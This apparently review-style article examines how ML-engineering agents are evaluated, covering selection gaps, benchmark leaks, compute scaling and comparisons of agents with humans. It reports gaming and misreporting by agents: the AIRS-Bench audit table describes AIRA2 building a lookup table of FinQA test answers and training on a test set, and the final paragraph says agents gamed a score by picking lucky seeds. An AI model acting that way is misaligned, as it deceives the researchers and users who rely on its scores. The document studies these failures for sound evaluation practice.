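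Running more sessions at once widened the gap between the oracle score and the submitted score. On the 14 harder tasks, three parallel copies of Malena raised the oracle score from 69.3 to 71.8, but the submitted score only from 66.5 to 67.8. In a 12-hour version with automatic time reminders, the oracle score rose from 63.2 to 70.4, but the submitted score only from 58.8 to 59.8.

Poor selection also explains much of the drop in Malena's medal rate when the copies could send one another messages. The rate fell by 22.4 points, but by only 7.4 points under oracle selection. The copies still found many medal-winning programs that the scaffold did not submit.

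Brilliantov and colleagues tried three remedies on independent sessions, with a total of 12 hours per run:

| Version | Self-selection | Oracle selection | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sessions, unchanged | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict validation rules in the prompt | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Shared baseline program with a careful split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| Hidden validation split, prepared in advance | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |

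The shared baseline, which started every session from the same simple program, reduced the gap most, but it did so by lowering the best score. The submitted score was no better than before. The rules in the prompt produced the highest submitted score, by about one point. The researchers caution that they had too few runs for strong conclusions, and the confidence intervals of all four submitted scores overlap.

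The hidden split did not help here, although it looks similar to the method that gained AIRA2 about 15 points. This is partly because even perfect selection could have added only 5.4 points to these runs. AIRA2 also uses scores to decide which programs the agents revise next, so an inaccurate score harms later revisions too, whereas independent sessions use their scores only once, at the end. The hidden split also removed training data, which probably accounts for some of the two-point drop in the oracle score.

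### What a scaffold can do

Fixed splits with outside scoring have the best evidence, at least for searches that build on earlier results. People still have to prepare the splits, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect agents to be able to do this eventually. The 80/10/10 division gives noisy scores on small datasets. With 200 labelled examples, each 10% part holds only 20, and at 80% accuracy the standard error of a score is about 9 points. For small datasets, a scaffold could instead use cross-validation with fixed folds, but this would use several times the compute for every candidate. It could also retrain the winner on all the labelled data before submitting it, which AIRA2 does not do.

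A fresh selection set added little in AIRA2, but it should matter more when the search is long and the validation set is small. It works best on a shortlist. If 1,000 equally good programs are scored on the selection set, the winner's score will be too high by 3.2 standard errors on average. If the search scores first narrow the field to ten, the average error falls to 1.5 standard errors. The selection set has to be new to the search because the finalists' search scores are already partly due to luck.

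The scaffold can also retrain the finalists with different random seeds, which control details such as a network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Suppose the true quality of five finalists has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the score of any one program has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds. If the scaffold retrains each finalist once and picks the one with the highest new score, its pick is on average 0.65 points better than a random finalist. With four new runs each, 20 in total, and a pick based on average score, the gain is 0.93 points. Repeating seeds cannot correct for an unrepresentative validation set, because every run is scored on the same examples.

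Ensembling avoids having to pick one program by averaging the predictions of the top few. Suppose three programs predict 10, 12 and 17 for a quantity whose true value is 12. Their squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, or 9.7 on average, while the averaged prediction of 13 has a squared error of 1. For squared error and log loss, an averaged prediction can never score worse than its members do on average. This keeps a scaffold from relying entirely on one program that scored well by luck, but the best member may still beat the ensemble, and the guarantee does not hold for accuracy.

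Brilliantov and colleagues did not test repeated seeds or ensembling the finalists, so the case for these two remedies rests on arithmetic rather than measured selection gaps. Neither replaces outside scoring, because a program with a false perfect score would still enter the shortlist, and an ensemble of three would give its predictions a third of the weight.

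## What happens when the test score picks the winner or the search finds a leak?

A scaffold has to choose its final program without seeing the test scores, but the researchers who grade its work can see them. If they report whichever attempt did best on the test, the published result leaves out the selection gap that a user of the same system would still face. Running more attempts can also raise the score without making the agent a better engineer, because one of them may come across the test answers or a winning solution.

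### Praxist: the best attempt that passes an audit

In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) tested their system, Praxist, on all 75 MLE-bench tasks. Twelve agents work on a task in parallel, an outside evaluator scores their programs, and the next round of agents builds on the results. Most tasks had a 24-hour limit, and the agents completed between one and nine rounds on each.

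For each task, Li and colleagues report only the highest-scoring official attempt that passed an integrity check. The check rejected 90,423 attempts, so the system made more than 1,200 attempts per task on average. Because the check rejected every attempt descended from a contaminated one, there were probably far fewer separate violations. On nine tasks, the check removed the line of work behind the best attempt, and Li and colleagues substituted a clean attempt by another agent, which lowered the medal on four of them.

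Praxist's reporting rule amounts to oracle selection with an audit. Praxist won medals on 60 tasks (80.0%), while Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, which Li and colleagues ran once on the same tasks, won medals on 55 (73.3%). When Toledo and colleagues let test scores pick the final program, medal rates rose by 9 to 13 points, more than Praxist's 6.7-point lead. If Claude Code's results are what it submitted at the end of each run, the reporting rule alone could explain the lead.

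Praxist also got a clean substitute when an attempt failed a check, whereas Claude Code was left with no score on five tasks after the benchmark's own screen for severe cheating, and these count as no medal. Claude Code finished five medals behind, so if Praxist won medals on all five of those tasks, the two systems won the same number on the other 70. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code had the better raw score on 36 of these 70 tasks and Praxist on 33, with one tie. Their cost result is more persuasive. Praxist used a cheaper model and reached similar scores for about $3,054, compared with $38,370 for Claude Code, though the selection rule helped it.

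Picking the winner by test score is riskier when the test set is small. On one task, agents predict a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans. The metric is AUROC, the chance that a program ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Claude Code scored 0.534 and won no medal, while Praxist scored 0.659 and won gold. If such a test set had 60 patients, half of them positive, a guessing program's AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.075, and the best of 50 independent guessers would average 0.67. Praxist's programs were not guessing, and chance tends to affect similar programs' scores in similar ways, so picking the best of them gains less from luck. But a gold at this level is still weak evidence of skill if the test score picked it from hundreds of attempts.

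Test scores may also have guided the search. In Praxist's general design, agents inherit the evaluator's results from earlier rounds. If that evaluator used the hidden test data on MLE-bench, the test set influenced which programs the agents developed, as well as which one Li and colleagues reported.

Li and colleagues disclose a similar choice in another case study, where Praxist searched for a stock-trading policy. They report the policy with the highest annual growth rate in the campaign, 53% compared with 23% for holding equal amounts of every stock. They state that they picked it afterwards, that they had tested it with only one random seed, and that it broke three hard constraints. Under its own rules, Praxist had confirmed a different policy, which had a lower growth rate but completed the full test with five seeds. The policy they reported gained 21.85% between January and May 2026,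 after its training period ended. Testing on later data is a good response to such a choice, but five months of returns are hard to judge without knowing what the market did.

### EurekAgent: one run against the top of the baselines' ranges

Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026), in *EurekAgent*, ran EurekAgent once on each of seven competitions from MLE-bench Lite and took the other agents' results from the public leaderboard. Where an agent had several runs, they used the upper end of its reported range. This helps the other agents, since one with a medal rate of 64% plus or minus 7 would enter the comparison at 71%.

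EurekAgent won medals in six of the seven competitions, and the next five agents had medal rates equal to five of seven. The rule makes this lead more credible than a comparison with the averages would, but it is still only one competition. An agent with a five-in-seven chance of a medal on every task would win six or more medals in 36% of seven-task tests. Xin and colleagues also chose the seven tasks. They sorted the 22 Lite competitions by how often earlier agents had won medals, then sampled from each difficulty level.

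The rule for the baselines was generous, but EurekAgent may have used test scores to choose among its own attempts. One run can include up to 36 working sessions, in 12 rounds of three. Agents can submit programs repeatedly to a hidden evaluator and get official scores back, whereas the standard MLE-bench tool only checks a file's format. Xin and colleagues do not say which data the evaluator used for the competitions. If it used a split of the training data, the arrangement resembles AIRA2's hidden scoring and the result is a fair single run. If it used the test data, EurekAgent had test scores to guide its search, and this advantage could easily outweigh the generous treatment of the baselines.

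Picking the best score afterwards does no harm when the score is itself the goal. Xin and colleagues also had EurekAgent place 26 circles in a unit square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Anyone can check a packing, and the best of a thousand packings is the best. But the result still depends on the checker, which allows circles to overlap, or to cross the edge, by one millionth. Enlarging every radius by half a millionth stays within this tolerance and adds 0.000013 to the total, exactly EurekAgent's margin over the previous best AI result (2.635999 against 2.635986). That earlier result used the same tolerance, so the comparison is even, but we can't tell from the scores whether the gain came from a better arrangement or from using more of the tolerance.

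### The audit of AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench

The shortcuts can be much larger in machine learning tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks drawn from recent research, each with a best published result. They used the same eight GPUs and roughly 72 hours as on MLE-bench, with three runs per task. AIRA2 beat the published result on 11 tasks, but the researchers then read all the solution code by hand and found problems in five of the 11.

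| Task | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| FinQA (questions about finance) | Downloaded the dataset's original files and built a lookup table of the test answers. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78 |
| SuperGLUE WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) | Trained on a public validation set that AIRS-Bench uses as its test set |
| APPS (programming problems) | Used a coding model whose training data probably included these or similar problems |
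| SICK, two tasks (comparing pairs of sentences) | Started from models that other researchers had already trained to compare sentences |

The problems are most serious on FinQA and SuperGLUE WSC, where the agent used the test answers. On APPS, contamination is likely but unproven. Hambardzumyan and colleagues object to the SICK cases because most of the performance came from the pretrained model's earlier training, so the results are weak evidence about the agent's own method. They do not call these cases explicit leakage, and many engineers would consider choosing a well-suited pretrained model good practice. The number of legitimate successes is six by their standard, which is the figure in their abstract, and nine if only direct use of test answers disqualifies a result.

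Four of the six clean results were predictions of molecular properties, where AIRA2 had 8% to 29% less error than the published results. The other two were a forecast of rideshare demand and Winogrande, another pronoun task. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that every success on language or code had a possible integrity problem, but they list Winogrande, a language task, as clean. Even so, shortcuts were most common where public datasets and pretrained models were easy to download, and the agent took them without being told to cheat.

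Hiding the labels does not prevent this, because the answers came from outside the scaffold. Auditing only record-breaking results is not enough either. On SQuAD, a reading test, AIRA2 reached 98.3% of the best published score using a model already trained on a larger version of the same dataset. That result broke no record, but it would still raise an average across tasks.

### Why more attempts find more leaks

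The pass@k formula applies to leaks as well as to honest successes. If each attempt has a 2% chance of finding a leak that gives it a winning score, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts finds one is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^k

The last column of the table assumes an audit that catches nine leaks in ten, which lowers the rate to 0.2% per attempt.

| Attempts per task | Without an audit | With an audit that catches 90% |
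|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 18.1% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 45.2% |
| 1,200 | over 99.9% | 90.9% |

Without an audit, an agent that could win medals only through leaks would win 1.5 medals on 75 tasks with one attempt per task, and 65 with 100 attempts per task if the test score picked the winner. An audit that works well for a few attempts can fail for a thousand. If researchers go down the ranking until an attempt passes, they will report the highest-scoring attempt in which the audit found no fault, and an undetected leak is likely to be near the top. Li and colleagues rejected many attempts, which shows that their check was active, but its reliability depends on how many leaks it missed.

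The 2% is invented, and the real risk varies between tasks. If a tenth of the tasks had a 20% chance of a leak per attempt and the rest had none, the average risk per attempt would still be 2%. But the share of affected tasks would reach 8.9% after ten attempts and could never exceed 10%. The AIRS-Bench results look more like this, with leaks concentrated in tasks whose answers are public.

Tree search also breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. A leak found early can spread to most of the tree, because a program that uses it scores well, the search policy picks that program again, and its descendants inherit the leak.

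The log-loss bug described earlier inflated only the validation score, so the hidden test would reveal the program's real quality and lower the reported result. Oracle selection does not use the validation score, so it removes this penalty and can hide a fault that would harm a real user. It also rewards a leak of test answers, which would not help her.

### Remembered solutions

An agent may also reproduce a winning Kaggle solution that its language model saw in training. Such a program can work very well on new data, so the test score is accurate, but the score is poor evidence of how the agent would do on a problem that nobody has solved. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list such recall among AIRA2's limitations. They also give the opposing argument that agents could start from published solutions and try to improve on them. That would be a sensible way to do research, but it would need a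 different test, in which the agent has to beat the best known solution.

Web access makes leaks a greater concern, because an agent working on an old Kaggle competition could find the winning code online. EurekAgent's planning sessions can search the web for existing open-source solutions, and Xin and colleagues enabled web search in all their experiments.

Brilliantov and colleagues dealt with contamination by checking for it directly, repairing faulty tasks, and adding NatureBench, a newer benchmark. A search for copied code would miss a model that learned in training which type of network won and then wrote new code for it. A newer benchmark is a better safeguard against this, as long as the model's training data ended before the benchmark's solutions appeared.

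### What a report should state

Readers can allow for most of these effects if researchers report a few facts:

- the number of whole runs and executed programs per task, for the new system and for each baseline;
- the score that chose the reported attempt, and whether the agents could see that score during the search;
- the result under self-selection, next to any result chosen by test score;
- what the audit looked for, how many medals it removed, and whether a disqualified attempt counted as a failure or got a substitute, with the same rule for every system;
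- whether the agents had web access, and whether solutions were public before the model's training data ended.

Brilliantov and colleagues follow the third point on MLE-bench, where they report results both with and without oracle selection. Their NatureBench success rates use only oracle selection, according to the caption. All three systems in that comparison had the same advantage, so oracle selection affects their ranking less than their success rates.

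Also reporting the self-selected result takes almost no extra work. The scaffold already has the validation scores, so the researchers only need to grade the program with the best one.

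## How much more do extra workers, hours and GPUs buy?

More attempts raise an agent's score but use more GPU time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured how the score grows with GPU time by running AIRA2 on MLE-bench-30 with one, four and eight H200 GPUs, with one worker per GPU. The table orders their results by total GPU-hours. All runs used Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the percentile ranks have standard errors of 3.4 to 3.9 points. The last column comes from a formula explained below.

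| GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | Percentile rank | Medal rate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 41.3 | 22.2% | 41.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 56.9 | 37.8% | 54.7 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 59.9 | 38.9% | 59.6 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 56.8 | 41.1% | 57.4 |
| 1 | 72 | 72 | 63.5 | 51.1% | 63.0 |
| 4 | 24 | 96 | 71.2 | 55.6% | 69.7 |
| 8 | 24 | 192 | 71.8 | 57.8% | 73.8 |
| 4 | 72 | 288 | 76.5 | 62.2% | 74.4 |
| 8 | 72 | 576 | 76.0 | 61.1% | 78.0 |

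Adding compute raises scores far more when the starting budget is small. Going from 3 to 24 GPU-hours added 16 to 19 points, while going from 192 to 576 added four. Extra workers also have diminishing returns. Going from one GPU to four added 13 to 16 points at every time limit, while going from four to eight added 3.0 points at three hours, 0.6 at 24 hours and nothing at 72.

### Eight workers or one, for the same GPU-hours

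Splitting a fixed amount of compute among many workers usually wastes some of it, because workers wait for one another or repeat one another's work. If eight workers with one GPU each had jobs lasting one, two, three and so on up to eight hours, a scaffold that waited for all of them before starting the next round would use only 36 of the 64 GPU-hours. AIRA2 avoids this waiting by giving each worker a new program to revise as soon as it finishes its previous one.

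At equal GPU-hours, eight workers start slightly behind one because they spend the first few GPU-hours writing unrelated first programs. They then lead by 3.1 percentile points at 24 GPU-hours, 5.2 at 96 and 7.5 at 144, according to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who attribute the lead to diversity. Several workers can revise the same program in different ways before anyone knows which revision is good, whereas a single worker follows one line at a time and gets stuck more easily.

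The eight-GPU system's two larger leads, at 96 and 144 GPU-hours, may be overstated. Eight GPUs use that much compute in 12 and 18 hours, but one GPU needs four and six days, and the stated protocol ends each run at 72 hours. The eight-GPU system's per-task scores average 68.8 after 12 hours. A lead of 5.2 would put the single GPU at 63.6, almost exactly its score at 72 hours, so the comparison may reuse that score. If the single GPU had kept improving as the formula predicts, it would have scored 1.2 points higher at 96 hours and 2.8 higher at 144, and the leads would be about 4.0 and 4.7 points.

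### A formula for the score

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the percentile rank P from the number of workers N and the hours t:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1)

g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

The researchers chose the formula's shape before fitting it. The score had to be 0 with no workers or no time and approach 100 with unlimited workers or time. Extra workers had to help less in longer runs, and extra hours had to help less when there were more workers. Fitting the formula to runs with one, two, four and eight workers gave α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854, with an R² of 0.98, so it accounts for 98% of the variation in the scores.

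For one worker and 24 hours, γt + 1 is 64.1 and βN + 1 is 5.85. Their base-10 logarithms are 1.807 and 0.767, so g is 0.973 × 1.807 × 0.767, or 1.35. This gives a P of 57.4, compared with a measured score of 56.8. Natural logarithms would give a P of 87.7, so the published constants work only with base 10.

### Splitting a fixed budget

The formula also gives the best way to divide a budget of C GPU-hours between workers and time. Since t = C/N, the task is to choose the N that makes log(γC/N + 1) × log(βN + 1) as large as possible. Write x for βN and y for γC/N. Adding workers raises x and lowers y, but their product is always βγC. Setting the derivative to zero gives

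(1 + x)/x × log(1 + x) = (1 + y)/y × log(1 + y)

Both sides are the same function, and it always increases, so the two sides can be equal only if x = y. Therefore

N* = √(γC/β) and t* = √(βC/γ)

The constant α and the base of the logarithm drop out. Because N* grows with the square root of the budget, doubling the budget means using about 1.4 times as many workers and running each about 1.4 times as long.

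| Budget in GPU-hours | Best number of workers | Hours per worker | Predicted percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 41.5 |
| 24 | 4 | 6 | 61.0 |
| 192 | 10 | 19.2 | 73.8 |
| 1,536 | 29 | 53 | 81.8 |

Each row has eight times the budget of the one above it. The first step adds about 20 points, the next 13 and the last 8. The last row is an extrapolation, because the largest run used 576 GPU-hours.

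The exact split between workers and hours matters little near the optimum. With 192 GPU-hours, anything from four workers for 48 hours to 24 workers for eight hours comes within about a point of the highest predicted score. One worker for 192 hours would score 66.9, and 64 workers for three hours would score 69.7.

Switching to a better model can improve results as much as a large increase in compute. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIRA2 scored 71.7 after 24 GPU-hours. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, it needed 192 GPU-hours to match that score. At 192 GPU-hours, the newer model scored 81.5. According to the formula, the older one would need about 1,500 GPU-hours to reach 81.5, again about eight times as many.

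### Tasks that respond to compute

Gains varied widely between tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list AIRA2's score on each of the 30 tasks at several points in the eight-GPU runs. Between 3 and 72 hours, AIRA2 gained at least 30 points on each of eight tasks, which together accounted for about 70% of the total improvement. On one of them, a question-answering task, its score rose from 49 to 98.

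AIRA2's percentile changed by less than five points on thirteen tasks. On seven of these, it was already above the 96th percentile after three hours and had almost no room to improve. On the other six, it was below the 40th percentile even after three days. These included predicting taxi fares (37th percentile), recommending clothes to shoppers (30th) and detecting toxic comments (8th). Similarly, repeated attempts raise pass@k only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves.

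Gemini 3.1 Pro did little better on five of the six tasks. On the remaining one, locating a moving smartphone, its three runs ranged from the 5th percentile to the 100th. Brilliantov and colleagues found that the benchmark's files for this task include the log of a reference receiver, from which an agent can work out the correct positions. The 100th-percentile score may therefore come from leaked data.

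### Limits of the formula

The six stuck tasks cast doubt on the assumption that the score approaches 100. If AIRA2's scores on those six did not change and it came first on all the others, its average would be 84.3. The formula gives higher averages than that beyond about 3,900 GPU-hours.

The formula also misses the levelling-off between four and eight workers. It predicts that the second four GPUs add 4.1 points at 24 hours and 3.6 at 72, against measured changes of 0.6 and −0.5. The standard errors are large enough that the true changes could match either set of figures, but the formula is too low for four GPUs at all three time points and too high for eight GPUs at the two later ones. It can still have a high R² because most of the variation comes from the steep climb in the first hours and the gap between one worker and several, which almost any smooth curve with diminishing returns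 would capture.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested whether the formula applies to another model. They reasoned that β describes how the workers cooperate, so it should stay the same when the model changes. They kept β fixed, refitted α and γ to Gemini 3.1 Pro runs with one or two workers, and then predicted the run with eight. The typical error was 3.6 points over the whole run.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro, eight workers | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
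|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted with α = 2.673 and γ = 0.481 | 62.4 | 82.5 | 86.9 |
| Measured | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

The prediction is good at 24 hours, but too low at the start and too high at the end. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the smaller γ to the newer model improving quickly and then leveling off. But in the formula, a smaller γ has the opposite effect, making the time factor grow fourfold instead of 2.4-fold between 3 and 72 hours. The runs with one or two workers may have improved more steadily than the run with eight.

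The refit also changes the recommended split of 192 GPU-hours, from ten workers for 19 hours to four workers for 48 hours. Using the formula with a new model would require calibrating it first, preferably with more than two workers. Hambardzumyan and colleagues limit their conclusion about parallel workers to AIRA2's design.

### Longer runs with other scaffolds

Earlier experiments found smaller gains from time and hardware. In 2024, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o in AIDE 100 hours per task instead of 24 and raised its limit from 500 programs to 5,000. The medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added the rest slowly, sometimes losing one when AIDE replaced a good program with a worse one. Taking the best of six separate 24-hour runs, 144 hours in all, gave a medal rate of 17.0%, but this used the test score to choose the best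 run.

Extra GPUs made no clear difference to that agent. It earned medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and the last figure has a standard error of 2 points. In the several two-GPU logs that Chan and colleagues read, the agent never tried to use the second GPU. AIRA2 avoids this failure because its scaffold, not the model, assigns a GPU to each worker.

In Toledo and colleagues' experiments, longer runs kept improving past 24 hours before declining, and the time limit affected which agent looked best. With DeepSeek R1, greedy search and Monte Carlo tree search performed clearly differently at three hours, all the agents performed about equally by ten hours, and their performance diverged again only after 19 hours.

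Scores level off even sooner with the strong models that Brilliantov and colleagues tested in 2026. With GLM 5.2, the best test score found so far rose quickly and then flattened after five to ten hours in every scaffold they plotted. MLEvolve was the slowest to flatten, and AiScientist caught up only in the last four hours or so. Later gains came mostly as sudden jumps, when an agent found a program clearly better than its earlier ones. An average of many runs can therefore rise slowly even though most individual runs are not improving.

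The independent coding sessions show how much of the gain from a longer search carries over to the submitted result. The figures are mean percentiles on 29 tasks with GLM 5.2.

| Budget | Submitted program | Best program by test score |
|---|---|---|
| One session of up to 6 hours | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| Independent sessions, 12 hours in total | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| Independent sessions, 24 hours in total | 64.2 | 71.0 |

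Going from 12 to 24 hours improved the best program's score by three points but the submitted program's by only 1.7, which is well within the confidence intervals. Agents also didn't use all the time available. When Brilliantov and colleagues allowed 12 hours, they stopped much earlier on average.

Reminding an agent to use the hardware more fully did not help. In 12-hour tests on 14 tasks, the agent received a short message whenever processor or graphics card use dropped below 50%, and its score fell by 7.8 percentile points (interval 1.7 to 13.9). An agent can keep the card busy without running useful experiments, and the messages may also have distracted it.

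In another experiment, they gave a single long session different total time limits, using DeepSeek V4 Pro and almost identical prompts. Longer limits led to better final results, but scores after the same number of hours differed considerably depending on the limit. The agent apparently paces itself, so its score six hours into a 24-hour run is a poor guide to what a six-hour run would achieve. AIRA2's 3-hour and 24-hour results were taken partway through 72-hour runs, so they and the formula fitted to them could have the same problem.

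### The cost of an attempt

In Brilliantov and colleagues' 24-hour runs with GLM 5.2, renting the A100 card costs more than using the model. The card rents for $24 to $85 a day, or about $1.00 to $3.54 an hour. That is between two thirds and seven eighths of the total cost for Malena, whose model use comes to $12.12, and more than 90% for AiScientist.

The difference comes from how the GPU and the model are billed. The GPU is rented for the full 24 hours, including the time when the agent is reading a log or writing code. The model costs money only when it reads or writes tokens, so it costs nothing while a network trains. Chan and colleagues report that o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens in one pass over the 75 tasks of MLE-bench. Those tokens would cost about $91 at the GLM 5.2 prices that Brilliantov and colleagues used ($0.35 per million input tokens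 and $3.12 per million output tokens). The 1,800 GPU-hours for the same pass would cost $1,800 to $6,375 at A100 prices.

Because Malena resends the whole earlier conversation on every turn, its model costs grow faster than its GPU costs. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a session of 400 turns adds 400,000 tokens but resends about 80 million. Doubling the session to 800 turns quadruples the resent tokens to about 320 million. Providers charge much less for text that the model has just processed. Brilliantov and colleagues assume a tenth of the normal input price because none of the scaffolds records how much text qualified for the discount, so the $12.12 is an estimate. Starting a second run resets the conversation, so running two 24-hour runs uses fewer tokens than one 48-hour session, at least until the session reaches its context limit and the scaffold summarises it.

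Model use can cost more than the GPU. Kimi K3 costs 1.6 times as much as GLM 5.2 for input and 4.5 times as much for output. A Malena run that used Kimi K3 and the same number of tokens would cost between $20 and $54 in model use, which could exceed the cheapest card rental. Expensive closed models can make model use the main expense. In the comparison with Praxist, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 cost $38,370 for 75 tasks, or about $512 per task. If the $512 covers only model use, it is at least six times the price of a day on an A100. For such an agent, the price of another attempt depends mainly on how many tokens the model reads and writes.

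AIRA2 is at the other extreme. One 72-hour run on eight GPUs takes 576 GPU-hours per task, which would cost $576 to $2,040 for the GPUs alone at A100 prices. AIRA2 used H200s, which usually cost more. By the formula for Gemini 3.0 Pro, going from 24 to 192 GPU-hours would cost roughly $13 to $46 per percentile point. Going from 192 to 1,536 would cost roughly $170 to $600 per point, if the formula still holds that far out.

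## Is it fair to compare an agent's best of k with one human attempt?

An agent's attempt and a person's attempt cost such different amounts that researchers have to choose what to hold equal when they compare the two. In RE-Bench (2024), METR held total time equal and scored agents by best-of-k, so an eight-hour human attempt could be compared with, for example, the best of sixteen half-hour agent runs. RE-Bench has seven AI research environments, with tasks such as speeding up a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics card) and training GPT-2 to answer questions. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The best agents scored four times as high as people when the total was two hours, but people were narrowly ahead at eight hours.

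The two-hour result needs some care because every human attempt lasted eight hours. The experts had planned for a full day, so their score at two hours presumably reflects what they had finished by then. A ratio can also make a small gap look large when both scores are low. For example, 0.04 is four times 0.01.

Jiang and colleagues report METR's results, in which AIDE with o1-preview overtook the experts within six hours, though people eventually caught up. On the kernel task, AIDE found a better solution than any of nine experts did "within 64 hours". They describe this as extended development time, but each attempt lasted eight hours, so the 64 hours are probably the total of eight attempts. If so, no expert had more than eight hours, and AIDE was compared with the best of eight human attempts drawn from nine.

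These results are from 2024 and no longer show whether agents or humans are ahead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reuses six of the tasks and requires an agent's score to reach the average of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR warns that those people's scores may be too high because they could use AI tools.

### A worked example

Suppose that human attempts at a task average 50 points and agent attempts average 40, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. The best of four attempts is then, on average, 20.6 points (1.03 standard deviations) above the mean.

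| Comparison | Agent | Human | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 40 | 50 | Human, by 10 |
| Agent's best of four, one human attempt | 60.6 | 50 | Agent, by 10.6 |
| Best of four on both sides | 60.6 | 70.6 | Human, by 10 |
| Agent's best of four, chosen by an imperfect score | 52.4 | 50 | Agent, by 2.4 |

The agent is equally capable in all four rows. In the second row, it wins about two thirds of its matches against a single human attempt, compared with 36% with only one run.

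The last row replaces oracle selection with selection by a score the user could see, such as a validation score, that has a correlation of 0.6 with the final result. The gain from selection shrinks in proportion to this correlation, from 20.6 points to 12.4. If people also chose among four attempts using the same kind of score, they would reach 62.4 and again lead by ten points.

By the same numbers, the agent with oracle selection needs two attempts to match one human attempt on average and ten to match the best of four human attempts. If both sides select with the imperfect score instead, those figures rise to three and twenty.

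METR's later rule, which sets the pass mark at the human average, would be equally sensitive to k. A single agent run would reach 50 points 31% of the time, and at least one of four runs would do so 77% of the time, compared with 50% for one human attempt.

### Newer comparisons and their k

Some newer benchmarks take the best of several human attempts. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems decide which experiments to run. Its 24 human experts have recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempt each task, and the best attempt becomes the human baseline. They get the same compute and elapsed time as the AI system, and the same coding agent writes their code. Each expert is paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand.

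Taking the better of two people raises the human score by 0.56 standard deviations on average. In the worked example, this would raise the baseline from 50 to 61.3, so a system that ran once and was exactly as good as the people would appear to be 11 points behind.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) reports each human attempt separately. Each task is to build an AI application that meets the needs of a simulated business user. Two people solved each task with a soft limit of four hours, and the benchmark compares each person's score with the agent's mean score over three successful builds. The agent scored below the stronger person on most tasks, and at or below both people on three tasks that the paper names. Neither side was consistently ahead.

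Some of that pattern would appear even if the agent and the people were equally good and their scores equally spread. The stronger of two people would then beat the mean of three agent builds on 71% of tasks, and that mean would fall below both people's scores on 29%. The mean also leaves out failed builds, so it overstates the agent's performance if there were any.

*ResearchGym* (2026) reports the mean and the best of three agent runs alongside results from human research. On one task the mean was 30.75 and the best was 80.4. On another, which uses a different scale, the mean was 580 and the best was 1,407. If the mean and the best come from the same three runs, the other two runs averaged about 6 on the first task and 166 on the second. A reader who saw only the best scores would greatly overestimate the agent's reliability.

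A published record is a best-of-k result for people, and k can be very large. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compares agents with the best human result on each of six tasks. It lists 72 agent configurations, 12 per task, and ten of them reached or passed the human record. Eight of those ten were on the same task, recognising emotions in text. On a forecasting task, the best agent had 34.7% more error than the record. Each human record is the best of all the methods that researchers had collected from the literature, and each agent score is the best performance in its configuration. Both benefit from selection, but nobody can tell from the scores how much.

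### What researchers can make equal

Total time is only one of the quantities that a comparison can hold fixed. Each one answers a different question.

| Held equal | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Is one agent run as good as one person's attempt? | An attempt can last half an hour or three months |
| Elapsed time | Who delivers a good result sooner? | The agent side can use any number of parallel copies |
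| Working hours | Who achieves more per hour of work? | An agent's hour costs much less than a person's |
| Money | Which is the cheaper way to get the result? | Prices and wages change, and setting up the agent costs money too |
| GPU-hours | Who learns more from the same experiments? | The cost of the person or the model that plans them |

The answers can differ widely for the same experiment. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) compared two of its authors with nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 means no improvement over the weak model, and 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had been trained on the correct labels. The table values the people's time at $150 an hour, the rate that *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*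 (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives for human researchers.

| | Two people | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 days | 5 days |
| Working hours | About 112, at eight hours a day | 800 |
| Cost | About $16,800 in pay, plus compute | About $18,000 for compute and model use |
| Best score | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The agents finished sooner and cost about the same, but they worked seven times as many hours in total. If working hours were equal, the result would depend on what the agents had found in their first 112 hours.

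Equal budgets would still leave large differences between the two sides. The two authors tuned four methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues list repeatedly picking lucky random seeds among the ways the agents gamed the score. They found that limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

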